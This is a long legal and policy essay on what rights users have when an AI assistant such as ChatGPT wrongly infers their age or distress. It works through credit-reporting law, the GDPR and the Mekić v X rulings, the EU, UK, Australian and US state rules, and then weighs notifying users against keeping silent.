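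The National Law Review raises another possible defence, the exclusion for a company's own transactions or experiences with a consumer. This exclusion seems a poor fit for a score that draws on outside data and millions of other people's applications. Eightfold has also said that the Match Score measures how well a candidate fits a particular job and is not a stand-alone score for the candidate. That distinction is technically sensible, but an employer still uses the score to decide which applicants to consider.

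TechTarget's opinion piece *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) argues that the plaintiffs are stretching a decades-old law and that legislators should settle the matter. Congress could write clearer rules for software that makes inferences. But courts apply old definitions to new products all the time, and if they left the question to Congress, applicants would go without these rights until it acted.

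The case moved to the federal court for the Northern District of California. Eightfold's July brief is the latest reported filing, and no ruling on its motion to dismiss has been reported. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) treats the case as a test of whether AI-generated scores bring a vendor under the Act. Mills's *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (2026) still described that question as open on 1 October.

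A victory would require employers to give applicants a copy of Eightfold's report, presumably including the score, before rejecting them. An applicant could then have a missing qualification added or a job she never held removed. But the dispute procedure would offer her little if all the facts were right and she thought she deserved a 4 instead of a 2. A victory would not directly help the teacher either, because Eightfold scores people for other companies, while OpenAI labels its own users.

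### Which parts would work for an assistant?

The notice would work best for AI assistants. A bank can send one without knowing whether the report is right, because it only needs to know that it relied on the report. OpenAI also knows when it applies an age label or sends a message to another model. The notice about worse loan terms is an especially good precedent for routing, since a user may not realize that a weaker model answered, just as a borrower may not realize that they are paying too much interest.

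Deciding when an answer is worse would be difficult, but the Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), where it had to decide when an insurer's first price for a new customer counted as an increase. The Court compared the price with what the customer would have paid if the insurer had not considered her credit report. A provider could likewise test its system with and without an inferred attribute. This is straightforward when the attribute leads to a particular restriction or changes which model responds, but much harder when it is only a pattern in the model's activations and the answers vary anyway.

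Deadlines would be easy to borrow too. Thirty days would be a long time for an adult to spend in the teen version of ChatGPT, but it would improve on OpenAI's help page, which gives no deadline for answering objections about age prediction. The duty to inform earlier recipients would also help when OpenAI has mistakenly alerted a parent or a trusted contact, because deleting the flag inside OpenAI would not reassure the person who received the alert.

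Disputing an entry, as people do with credit files, would work well for some of what an assistant stores. A memory or safety summary is like an entry in a credit file because the provider can check it against the conversation it came from. But the teacher can dispute only what she can read, and OpenAI describes no way for her to read a safety summary.

Unlike an entry in a credit file, an age label doesn't come from a furnisher, an outside company that OpenAI could ask to verify it. OpenAI's own records would only confirm that the classifier produced the label, so the company would need outside evidence to check it, such as the user's date of birth.

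The rule that an agency must delete what it cannot verify would then be a problem, because OpenAI usually has no document showing that a flagged user is a child. A 15-year-old could dispute the label and wait for it to disappear. A mistaken deletion from a credit report mainly costs lenders money, which they can cover by charging more, but mistakenly deleting an age label could harm a child. It therefore seems reasonable to expect the teacher to provide some evidence of her age, as long as she can do so quickly and without much intrusion.

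When a flag concerns distress or bad intent, the user has no evidence that could settle whether it is correct. A strict deletion rule would then remove almost every disputed flag, while keeping every flag unless the user disproved it would make disputes pointless. The Act's procedure for checking an entry against a furnisher's records gives a reviewer no way to judge what the user meant.

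## Which other laws already reach an assistant's inference?

The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives the teacher little protection because OpenAI doesn't share its age label. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers companies that use information about identifiable people, whether or not they share it.

Legislators wrote most of the other relevant laws for other problems, such as deleted posts, children on pornography sites or automated hiring, and some of those laws don't cover chatbots at all. For each law, it matters whether an inference counts as information about the user, how seriously a decision must affect her before the law applies, and whether she then gets notice, reasons, human review or correction. Two users make good test cases, supposing each could live in any of the jurisdictions. One is the teacher. The other writes to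 ChatGPT about her divorce and gets a reply from a different model because a classifier labelled her message a sign of acute distress.

### Is a guess about someone her personal data?

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a trainee accountant's exam script and the examiner's comments on it were his personal data, because opinions and assessments count as long as they relate to the person. "Probably under 18" is an assessment, and it relates to the teacher once OpenAI attaches it to her account.

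A provider could cite an earlier case, *YS and Others* (2014). The Court held that the facts in an official's legal analysis of a residence application were personal data but the analysis itself was not, partly because the applicant could not check it for accuracy. By the same reasoning, a classifier's internal workings might not count as personal data, but the label is unlikely to escape, because it looks much more like the examiner's verdict.

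Article 15 therefore lets the teacher ask for a copy of the label and any score stored with it. The company generally has one month to reply, or three if the request is complex. This right may matter more to the second user, because it also covers a safety summary about her that she has no other obvious way to read. But she would have to suspect that the summary existed, and it might expire before the reply arrived. There may be nothing to copy if ChatGPT switched models without recording why, or if a model changed its tone because of something in its activations.

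She can also object under Article 21 if the company justifies its use of her data by its own legitimate interests. The company must then stop using the data unless it shows compelling grounds that override hers. The one-month limit applies to objections too, so the company has a deadline even though OpenAI's help page gives none. Protecting children is a strong reason to run age prediction in general, but a weaker reason to keep running it on a 30-year-old who has offered to prove her age another way.

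### Can she have a wrong guess corrected?

Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected without undue delay. Lawyers disagree about how this works when the data is a guess.

Suppose OpenAI's record gives the teacher a 0.93 probability of being under 18. If the classifier produced that number, the record is accurate in one sense, even though she is 30. European data protection authorities discussed a similar example in guidelines on profiling finalised in 2018, in which a surgery's computer places a patient in a group that is likely to develop heart disease, and he never develops it. The authorities accepted that people can seek rectification of a score as well as of the data behind it, but concluded that this profile is not necessarily inaccurate, since it only describes a risk. The patient can add a statement of his own.

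*Nowak* offers the teacher a better argument, because the Court held that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data. An exam candidate cannot "correct" his wrong answers afterwards, because the script is meant to record what he knew on the day. But he could have the record corrected if the examiners had mixed up his script with someone else's. OpenAI keeps an age label to treat minors as minors, and for that purpose a label that classes a 30-year-old as a minor is inaccurate, whatever the estimated probability was.

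In *Deldits* (2025), the Court also considered how much proof an organisation may demand. A refugee wanted Hungary to correct the gender in its asylum register. The Court held that the authorities could ask for reasonably necessary evidence, but could not insist on proof of surgery. By analogy, OpenAI can ask the teacher to prove her age, but perhaps cannot limit her to a face scan or a passport if something less intrusive would be enough.

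Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European law already gives people some rights to the evidence they need to challenge a decision. They distinguish mistakes in the data about a person from "neglected overruling evidence", a fact the model did not use that would have changed the outcome. The teacher's passport is evidence of this second kind. If OpenAI had instead stored the wrong time zone for her, an access request might reveal the mistake.

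The woman writing about her divorce probably has neither. Like the heart disease profile, a note that she "showed signs of acute distress" can be a fair reading of her message and still be wrong about her. She can add a statement, and if she disputes the note's accuracy, she can ask OpenAI under Article 18 to restrict its use of the note while it checks. OpenAI may still keep the note afterwards.

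Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, of the University of Oxford, wanted to close this gap. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), they argued that European law treats inferences as "economy class" personal data, with weaker protection than the facts people supply. They proposed a new right for high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, or that are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain:

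- why the data is an acceptable basis for it;
- why the inference is relevant to the decision;
- whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could then challenge an inference that failed these tests.

An inference about distress fits their definition well because it is intimate and nearly impossible to verify. The third test would also put pressure on OpenAI to publish the error rates of its age prediction.

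But a reasonable inference can still be wrong. A regulator might well accept a classifier that is right about 95% of adults, and the other 5% would still need a way to get the label removed. The proposed right is better suited to stopping companies from making unreasonable inferences than to helping someone when a reasonable one is wrong. Ordinary rectification may be more useful for the teacher.

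### When is an automated decision serious enough?

The GDPR's strongest protection, Article 22, covers decisions that a company bases solely on automated processing and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, she can give her side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

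The Court of Justice read "decision" broadly in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). A lender had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave it a score for her. SCHUFA argued that the lender made the decision. According to the case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman could have been left without an explanation, because the lender that made the decision could not explain the score, and SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision.

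This could apply to Persona, which sends OpenAI an age estimate from a selfie. If OpenAI always follows the estimate, Persona may be making the decision in the Court's sense. With the classifier inside ChatGPT, it is clear who makes the decision, because OpenAI both produces the label and acts on it. It is still unclear whether being treated as a teenager is significant enough for the law to apply.

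The closest case so far concerns Danny Mekić, a legal academic in Amsterdam. In October 2023 he shared an article on X about criticism of EU plans to scan private messages for child abuse images. The post triggered X's detection system, and his account disappeared from search results. X did not tell him, and he found out because other users could not find him. X lifted the restriction after five days, again without telling him.

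The Amsterdam District Court (2024) ruled on 4 July that X had made an automated decision when it restricted Mekić. X had argued that humans set the system's parameters, but the court considered this irrelevant because no human took part in the decision itself. A later review would count as human involvement only if the reviewer had the authority to change the result and considered all the relevant information.

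The court also found the effect significant, because Mekić used the account professionally and an association with child abuse could have had severe consequences. X was entitled to restrict the account while it investigated, but it should have told him at the time that it had done so and what might happen next, so that he could object. The court ordered X to answer his request for access within a month or pay €4,000 a day.

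A Belgian court made a similar distinction when Tom Vandendriessche, a member of the European Parliament, sued Meta for removing posts and placing hidden limits on his reach. BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices* reports that the court treated both as automated decisions but found only the hidden limits significant, because they greatly reduced his audience. The European Audiovisual Observatory adds that mentioning "automated processing" in a privacy statement did not satisfy Meta's duty to inform users.

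The teacher's case is weaker than Mekić's in that nobody else can see her label and it carries little stigma. But the label may last much longer than five days, and under the guidelines that the Amsterdam court applied, a prolonged effect, or one that changes a person's choices, is a sign of significance. She has a respectable argument if she relies on ChatGPT for work and cannot use Persona, but an adult who clears the label in two minutes probably does not. A user whose Instagram account is deactivated because Meta takes her for a 12-year-old has a much stronger case than either of them.

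A single reply from another model almost certainly does not affect a user enough for Article 22 to apply. An alert to a relative or the police could affect the second user far more, but OpenAI has people review a conversation before it sends an alert, so the decision is no longer solely automated. Article 22 therefore does not cover the most serious consequences, though she keeps her rights to access and rectification. She could also argue that Article 22 still applies because the review was a formality, since an exhausted reviewer who approves every flag would not meet the Amsterdam court's test.

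The GDPR restricts the use of data about health, including mental health, and in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) the Court of Justice held that the restriction on sensitive data applies whether or not the information is correct. A provider that records a user as a suicide risk therefore needs a special justification, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The exception for saving a life applies only if the person cannot give consent, which is hard to argue when she is able to type messages to the assistant. These rules don't require a provider to ignore a user in danger, but they suggest that a lasting note about her mental state needs more legal support than a gentler reply.

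### How much must a company reveal?

If Article 22 applies, the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025), which concerned a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how, and that handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may also be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

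The refused contract would have cost €10 a month, and an Austrian court had already found a breach of the GDPR. This suggests that a refusal can count even when little money is involved, and a ChatGPT subscription can cost more than €10 a month.

The Court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold something as a trade secret must show it to a court or regulator, which then weighs the two sides' interests. In Mekić's case, for example, X gave him notes from its internal moderation log but blacked out large parts of them. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the full notes and, on 14 April 2026, rejected most of X's reasons. ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) reports that X could not explain why showing Mekić his own labels would help anybody get round its systems, and that a general risk was not enough. The appeal court let X give the day of automated actions without the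 exact time, because exact times might help people who run bots.

For ChatGPT's age prediction, OpenAI could probably refuse to reveal its threshold or the precise weight of each signal, since a 15-year-old might use them to pass for an adult. It would have more trouble refusing to confirm that the teacher has been labelled, when that happened and which kinds of activity contributed. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* (van Bruggen, 2026), the Dutch state secretary for justice told parliament that the ruling applied existing law to one case without reinterpreting it, but that it showed that grounds for refusing access succeed only in exceptional circumstances.

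That also took Mekić two and a half years. The state secretary answered that enforcing the judgment is a matter for the parties. Few people would go through this over homework reminders.

European legislators may narrow some of these rights. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that would reword Article 22 and make it easier to refuse access requests made for purposes other than protecting personal data. X had made a similar argument against Mekić's request, pointing out that he was a journalist writing a doctorate on automated decisions. The District Court rejected the argument because he was entitled to see his data whatever else he might do with it.

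### Do Europe's platform and AI laws cover assistants?

Mekić brought a second case about the same restriction, under the Digital Services Act. Article 17 of that Act requires hosting services, which store material for their users, to send a statement of reasons when they restrict a user's content or account. The statement must cover:

- what the restriction is and, where appropriate, how long it will last;
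- the facts behind it;
- whether the company used automated means;
- the law or contract term it relies on;
- how to seek redress.

On 5 July, a different judge of the Amsterdam District Court (2024) found that X's messages to Mekić did not meet these requirements. One was an automatic reply that referred him to the help centre. X argued that it handles too many posts to reasonably explain itself to everyone, but the court expected more effort from a large platform. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) notes that a company has to provide the statement without being asked. It adds that Article 17 has exceptions for deceptive commercial content and for law enforcement, but no general exception for explanations that might help people evade moderation.

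ChatGPT stores conversations and files, so it may well count as a hosting service, at least in part. But Article 17 applies only when a company restricts someone because their content is illegal or breaks its terms. OpenAI moved the teacher who asked about triangles to the teen version, and routed the message about a divorce, for other reasons, so neither user is likely to be owed a statement of reasons. A developer whose account OpenAI suspends for "cyber abuse" has a much better claim, because the company is acting on prompts that it believes violate its policy. The bare warning emails that some developers received would be hard to defend as statements of reasons if a suspension followed.

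The complaint routes are narrower because they apply to online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, and a private chat does not do that. Article 20 lets a user complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to a certified outside body. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, platforms should also let users complain about a wrong age assessment, which is what the teacher needs, but these guidelines are also written for platforms.

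According to a recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system can qualify as a very large platform or search engine. If ChatGPT's search feature counts as a very large search engine, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks the feature poses to society. The complaint system in Article 20 would still not apply, because it covers only platforms.

The contract-law part of Mekić's second case carries over most easily to chatbots. X's terms allowed it to withdraw paid features at any time and for any reason. The court held that X could not rely on this term because it was unfair to consumers, and that X had broken its contract by hiding a paying customer's account. A ChatGPT subscriber who pays for a particular model and gets another without being told could make a similar argument. The claim would not be worth much money, since Mekić had asked for $1.87, but it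 would not depend on whether ChatGPT is a platform or how distressing the experience was.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also gives people a right to an explanation. When a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, she can ask the organisation to explain the main elements of the decision and the role a high-risk AI system played in it. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right covers decisions that a human made with a system's help.

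It is unclear whether the right in Article 86 applies yet. *Article 113*, as amended in July 2026, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general start date and makes no exception for Article 86, so the right formally applies already. But the amendment postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify systems such as credit scoring and recruitment software as high-risk. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until then. A customer could reply that Article 86 refers to systems listed in an annex, which already exists. Another provision exempts many older systems until their designs change significantly, so some people may have to wait even longer.

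None of this is likely to matter to the teacher. The annex covers uses such as recruitment, exams, credit and policing, but not working out whether a chatbot's user is an adult. It does include emotion recognition systems, but the Act defines these as relying on biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so a classifier that reads the text of a message about a divorce falls outside the definition. If the same user spoke to ChatGPT and a system inferred distress from her tone of voice, that system could meet the definition, and the provider might have to tell her it was operating.

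### What happens in Britain and Australia when an age check is wrong?

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 deals with the teacher's problem more directly than any EU law. Under section 21, services on which users can encounter each other's content must hear complaints from people who cannot access something because an age check got their age wrong. The duty applies to services that children are likely to use. The complaints procedure must be easy to find and use, and the company must take appropriate action if it upholds a complaint. Section 32 places a similar duty on search services.

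Many chatbots fall outside the Act. Ofcom, the regulator, says the Act does not cover a chatbot that talks to one user at a time, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot produce pornography. ChatGPT searches the web and offers group chats, so the Act probably covers at least parts of it. But the complaint must concern both a check that the company uses to meet its child-safety duties under the Act and content that the user cannot access. OpenAI could reply that age prediction is its worldwide policy and that a cautious answer is not blocked content. The first reply seems weak, since one system can serve two purposes. The second is harder to answer, because ChatGPT never wrote the franker answer, so nobody can identify what was withheld.

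In February 2026, the government promised to bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content. That would not extend the right to complain about an age check, which is part of the rules on protecting children.

British data protection law is more useful here. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22 in February 2026. Companies now have more freedom to make significant decisions automatically, as long as they don't use sensitive data. In return, they must inform people about those decisions and let them respond, contest the outcome and obtain human intervention. The duty to inform helps people who would not have thought to ask, but it applies only to significant decisions, so the teacher faces the same argument as in Amsterdam.

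A second change applies regardless of how serious the effect was or whether the organisation runs a social network. Since 19 June 2026, organisations have had to give people a way to complain about the use of their data, acknowledge a complaint within 30 days, look into it and report the outcome. The woman writing about her divorce could therefore complain about a safety summary, although OpenAI would not have to agree with her.

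Australia has barred under-16s from having accounts on the main social media platforms since 10 December 2025. In its guidance, the regulator, eSafety, expects platforms to let people wrongly identified as under 16 ask for a review. The law also prevents platforms from making government identification the only way to prove one's age. Both rules would help the teacher, but they apply to services whose purpose is to let people interact with each other, so they don't cover ChatGPT. Separate industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require some chatbots to check users' ages before providing sexual or other harmful material.

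Australia's Privacy Act, which does cover companies such as OpenAI, defines personal information as information "or an opinion" about a person, whether true or not, so Australians don't need a court case to establish that an inference counts as personal information. A company must take reasonable steps to correct information that is inaccurate or misleading for its purpose. If it refuses, it must give written reasons and attach the person's statement to the record if she asks. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must also describe the kinds of automated decisions that could significantly affect people. The teacher may learn from such a general description that she could be misclassified, but she won't learn whether she has been.

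### What do California and Colorado add?

The California Consumer Privacy Act's definition of personal information explicitly includes inferences that a business draws to create a profile of a consumer's characteristics, psychological trends, behaviour or abilities. In a formal opinion in March 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that consumers can request inferences a business generated internally, even if it drew them from public information. The business does not have to reveal the algorithm.

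The reference to a profile may exclude some of what an assistant does. The attorney general said, for example, that a business would not create a profile by working out a full postcode to deliver a parcel. OpenAI could say the same of a classifier that reads one message, picks a model and keeps nothing. A safety summary, or an age label that governs an account for months, looks much more like part of a profile.

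Californians can also ask a business to correct inaccurate information, and it has 45 days to respond, or 90 if it needs an extension. It may refuse if the information is more likely than not to be accurate, considering all the circumstances. Under this standard, the teacher's passport should be enough to get a correction. If a business refuses to correct health information, the consumer can add a statement of up to 250 words for each item she disputes. The woman writing about her divorce could explain that she was upset and in no danger, and OpenAI would have to keep her explanation with the record.

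The state's new rules on automated decisions are stronger but cover much less. Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027 if they use technology to replace, or substantially replace, human judgement in significant decisions. They will have to notify people beforehand, explain the logic and outcome on request and, in many cases, offer a way to opt out or appeal to a human. But the rules define significant decisions as those about financial services, housing, education, employment or healthcare, and restricting a chatbot is not among them. The education category concerns matters such as admission to a course, rather than choices like OpenAI's steering of the teacher towards Study Mode.

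Another Californian law, the Digital Age Assurance Act, could limit how readily a provider overrides a user's stated age. As passed in 2025, it requires operating systems from January 2027 to ask for a user's age when someone sets up a device, and to send apps a signal with the age range. App developers must treat the signal as the main evidence of age unless they have "clear and convincing" information that it is wrong. American courts use that phrase for a standard of proof well above "more likely than not". A classifier that flags anyone with a 30% chance of being a minor would be very unlikely to meet it. OpenAI might argue that it is free to offer safer settings to anyone, and the Act does not clearly rule this out.

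On 14 May 2026, Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189, which replaced a broader 2024 law on high-risk AI before that law had taken effect. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), the new law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes a shift from general risk management to disclosures, explanations after a bad outcome, correction and meaningful human review.

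These are nearly all the remedies the teacher could want, but they apply only when a system that processes personal data "materially influences" a consequential decision. Particle's *Colorado Narrows AI Law and Shifts Oversight to Decision-Level Disclosure* lists the areas the law covers as employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare, education and essential government services. The teacher could seek these remedies if a Denver school used an AI score to reject her job application, but not if ChatGPT wrongly inferred that she was a pupil.

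*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy organisation EPIC, criticises the law for exempting many of the industries most likely to use such systems. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so a person whose request for human review goes unanswered cannot sue.

### The laws side by side

The table assumes that each user lives where the law applies. "Serious" means a legal or similarly significant effect.

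| Law | Covers an inference? | How serious must the effect be? | What it offers | Teacher labelled a minor | User routed for distress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR: access, rectification, objection | Yes | Any effect | A copy, correction, a chance to object | Yes; her age is provable | Yes, if a record exists; correction is doubtful |
| GDPR: Article 22 | Yes | Serious, with no real human involvement | Notice, reasons, human review | Arguable if the restriction lasts | Unlikely for one reply |
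| EU AI Act: Article 86 | Yes, from a listed high-risk system | Serious | An explanation | No | No, unless perhaps a system analyses her voice |
| EU Digital Services Act | Only through a restriction on content or an account | Any restriction for illegal content or a breach of terms | Notice and reasons; complaints on platforms | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| UK Online Safety Act | Yes, a wrong age assessment | Loss of access to content | A complaint and appropriate action | Possible for parts of ChatGPT | No |
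| UK data protection law | Yes | Any effect for complaints; serious for human review | A complaint and correction; notice and human review | Yes for a complaint | Yes for a complaint |
| Australian Privacy Act | Yes, as an "opinion" | Any effect | Access, correction, written reasons for a refusal | Yes | Yes, if a record exists |
| California: privacy rights | Yes, if part of a profile | Any effect | Access, correction, a statement on health data | Yes | Probably for a stored summary |
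| California: automated decisions, from 2027 | Yes | A decision in a listed area, such as employment | Notice, reasons, an opt-out or appeal | No | No |
| Colorado SB 26-189, from 2027 | Yes | A decision in a listed area, such as lending | Notice, reasons, correction, human review | No | No |

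## When must a user be told, and when may a provider stay silent?

Many of the rights in the previous section begin with a request, so a user who isn't told about an inference may never use them. However, a notice that helps her could also help someone else get around a safeguard, and too many notices would help nobody.

### What should trigger a notice?

A provider could notify users when it forms an inference about them, when it stores one, when the inference changes the service, or only when the change makes the service worse.

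Notifying users of every inference would be close to useless. If the teacher sends 40 messages a day and each supports three guesses about her, she would get 120 notices a day, nearly all about guesses that have no effect. In many cases the provider could not send these notices anyway, because it does not know what its model has inferred from her writing.

Storage is a better trigger for notice, because a stored inference can affect the user months later and she can correct it before it does any harm. The notice is rarely urgent, so a list she can open when she likes may be enough.

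Notifying a user of every change in the service would be too much, since she doesn't need a message each time the assistant guesses that she wants metric units. Credit law avoids this problem by requiring adverse action notices only for bad outcomes. But then somebody has to decide which outcomes are bad, and OpenAI and a user it has misread may well disagree about whether switching her to a more careful model counts.

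It seems easier to ask whether the inference overrode something the user had chosen or could already use. The teacher was using the adult version of ChatGPT, and the woman writing about her divorce had selected a model, so both would get a notice, and nobody would have to decide which version or model is better. This test would miss the user who gets a worse answer because of her dialect, but so would any other trigger that depends on the provider knowing what happened.

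### Which form could she act on?

The teacher can't learn from a general policy that ChatGPT has misjudged her age, and she may not read the policy anyway. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 people to join a fictitious social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms requiring them to give up their first-born child as payment. Policies are still useful to journalists and regulators, who read them as part of their work.

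Notice is most useful to a user when it comes as the provider acts. The teacher can start verifying her age, and a user whose message went to another model can add context or ask again. Even if that user can do nothing about the switch, she knows why the answer sounds different.

A status that a user can look up in her settings works well for an age label, which lasts, but poorly for routing, because the original model may be back before she checks. A log of recent switches would fix this, but anyone who shares her phone could read it. A partner could learn on which evenings ChatGPT had flagged her as suicidal, which she might not want them to know.

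Telling users only when they ask, as ChatGPT does with its unannounced routing, mostly helps people who already suspect something. A short message when the provider acts, plus a status indicator for any lasting measure, would cover most cases.

### The case for silence

Providers can have good reasons for not telling users what they have inferred. If a 15-year-old posing as an adult learns that ChatGPT has moved her to the teen version, she can open a new account and try to seem older, for example by asking about mortgages and doing her homework elsewhere. If this works, she loses protections that she may be too young to judge whether she needs.

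Attackers are more patient and better organised than honest developers. An attacker can send hundreds of variations of a request, use the provider's notices to learn which ones are detected, and sell the list. An honest developer may gain only a little convenience from the same notice, while a successful attack could harm thousands of people who never used the tool.

Notice could harm a user in distress. Suppose she types that she can't cope, and a banner tells her that a system has classified her as a suicide risk. She might take it as a diagnosis, or feel watched and stop talking about her distress to anyone. Switching to a more careful answer without telling her would avoid these harms.

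People also learn to ignore notices that appear too often. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million browser security warnings. Chrome users clicked through about a quarter of warnings about malware and phishing, but 70% of warnings about a website's security certificate. People evidently do heed some warnings, but if a provider sends many trivial ones, users may also dismiss an important one, such as a notice that their mother is getting an alert.

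### When is it worth changing one's behaviour?

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the evasion problem as a game between Jury, who designs a classifier, and Contestant, who may change his input after learning about the classifier. Jury wants to classify Contestant by his original input. Contestant wants a favourable label, but any change he makes lowers his payoff.

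He changes his behaviour when the gain from the new label exceeds the cost. If the gain is b, each point of change costs c and he needs to move d points, he moves when

b > c × d.

Suppose a provider gives each account a score from 0 to 100 and treats anyone who scores 60 or more as a minor. A teenager values the adult version at 5 units and loses 0.2 units for each point she lowers her score, because she has to avoid homework questions or take them elsewhere. She will therefore lower it by at most 25 points. A 15-year-old who starts at 80 has to drop a little over 20 points and loses just over 4 units, so she does it. One who starts at 90 would lose more than 6 units, so she stays in the teen version.

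The provider can anticipate this and lower the threshold to 35. Anyone who started at 60 or above would then have to drop more than 25 points, which isn't worth it. Hardt and colleagues prove a much more general version of this result. For certain cost functions, an efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error, even though people respond to the classifier.

The lower threshold, however, also catches the teacher, who scores 50 and was unaffected by the original rule. She now has to shed just over 15 points to keep what she already had. A typical user would lose about 3 units by doing this, but homework is her job, so suppose she loses 0.4 units per point. She would lose more than 6 units to keep something worth 5, so she ends up in the teen version. A rule designed to withstand evasion can therefore punish honest people who find it hard to change or don't know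 that they should.

This gives the argument for secrecy some support, since the provider can keep the threshold at 60 if nobody knows how to lower their score. But the model assumes that Contestant knows how the classifier works, and a notice need not reveal that. The theory also does not show how many teenagers would try to lower their scores.

### Three things a provider could disclose

A provider could tell a user that it took some action, what attribute it inferred, or which signals it based that inference on. The four worries apply much more to some of these disclosures than to others.

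| | Minors pass as adults | Attackers learn what is detected | The label hurts someone in distress | Notices go unread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The action: "Another model answered this message" | Slight risk | Some risk, if they can retry at once | Slight risk | Yes, if frequent |
| The attribute: "We think you are under 18" | Slight risk | Some risk | Serious risk | Adds little |
| The signals: "Evening use and homework raised your score" | Serious risk | Serious risk | Some risk | Longer messages may lose readers |

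Telling the teacher about the action and the attribute barely affects c, the cost of changing a score. A teenager already knows that she is a teenager, and the restrictions would soon show her that ChatGPT had classified her as one. But disclosing the signals would show her exactly what to change. OpenAI makes roughly this distinction, though the examples of signals on its help page already give a teenager a rough idea of what to avoid.

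The safest arrangement is to notify users and let them appeal with evidence that is hard to fake, such as proof of age. The notice is then much less useful to a 15-year-old trying to pass as an adult, unless she can use an older sister's face or passport.

Even telling attackers that action was taken can be risky, because they can rephrase a request in seconds and use each notice to search for a wording that works. But a block or refusal gives them the same information. Silence protects a safeguard only when its effect is hard to see, as with a switch of models, and a skilled attacker could find the switch in the logs, as the Codex subscriber did. Ordinary users are the most likely not to notice the switch. A provider that still fears repeated testing could delay the notice or report several switches together at the end of the day.

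When a notice tells a user that she seems distressed, most of the harm comes from naming the distress. "Another model answered this message" describes what ChatGPT did and makes no claim about her state of mind. She may guess the reason, especially if she has read about the policy, but that is gentler than a banner announcing it, and a link could offer more detail. OpenAI already warns users before it may alert a trusted contact, so it evidently thinks that some people at serious risk can cope with a notice. It would be odd to consider it more dangerous to tell them about a change of model.

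A few cases justify complete silence for a while. If OpenAI refers someone to the police because he appears to be planning an attack, telling him could lead him to destroy evidence or act sooner. This reason for silence weakens once the police have investigated, and it does not apply to the woman writing about her divorce.

### The no-fly list

American courts have considered secrecy in a much more dangerous setting, the no-fly list, which names people who may not board flights to, from, within or over the United States. The list is part of a terrorist watchlist that contained more than a million names in 2024. Before 2015, a traveller turned away by an airline could complain to the Department of Homeland Security. After a review, the department sent a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that the traveller was on the list.

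In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon heard a challenge from thirteen citizens. Ayman Latif, a Marine Corps veteran, could not board a flight home from Egypt. He missed the evaluations he needed to keep his disability benefits and lost $899 a month.

The court applied the usual constitutional test for fair procedures, weighing the travellers' interests, the risk of a mistake and how much that risk would fall with better procedures, and the government's interests. It gave national security heavy weight and said it would not order the government to disclose classified information. The government still lost, because travellers who don't know the accusation can only guess what evidence to send, which leaves officials and judges reviewing a one-sided file.

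Such mistakes can last a long time. The court described how an official mistakenly nominated a woman named Ibrahim for the no-fly list in 2004. The government soon took her off the list but did not discover the original error until 2013, and she had trouble with visas for years.

The court considered notice especially important because officials need only a reasonable suspicion to list somebody, which is a low standard. The same reasoning applies to age prediction. A provider that sets a low threshold knows it will flag many adults as minors, so it has more need to hear from them than a provider that acts only when it is almost certain.

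The plaintiffs asked the government to notify only people whom an airline had already turned away, not everyone on its list. The court required the government to tell these travellers their status and the reasons for it, in enough detail to let them respond. The government could summarise the secret material or show it to a lawyer with security clearance. It could withhold the reasons altogether only after considering the individual case, and a court had to be able to review that choice.

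The government changed its procedure in 2015. A citizen or permanent resident now gets a letter stating whether they are on the no-fly list. If they are on it and ask for more information, a second letter identifies the criterion they met and, where possible, summarises the evidence. They can reply before the head of the Transportation Security Administration makes a final decision, which an appeals court can review. The government also told several of the original plaintiffs that they were not on the list. It could presumably have told them years earlier with little risk.

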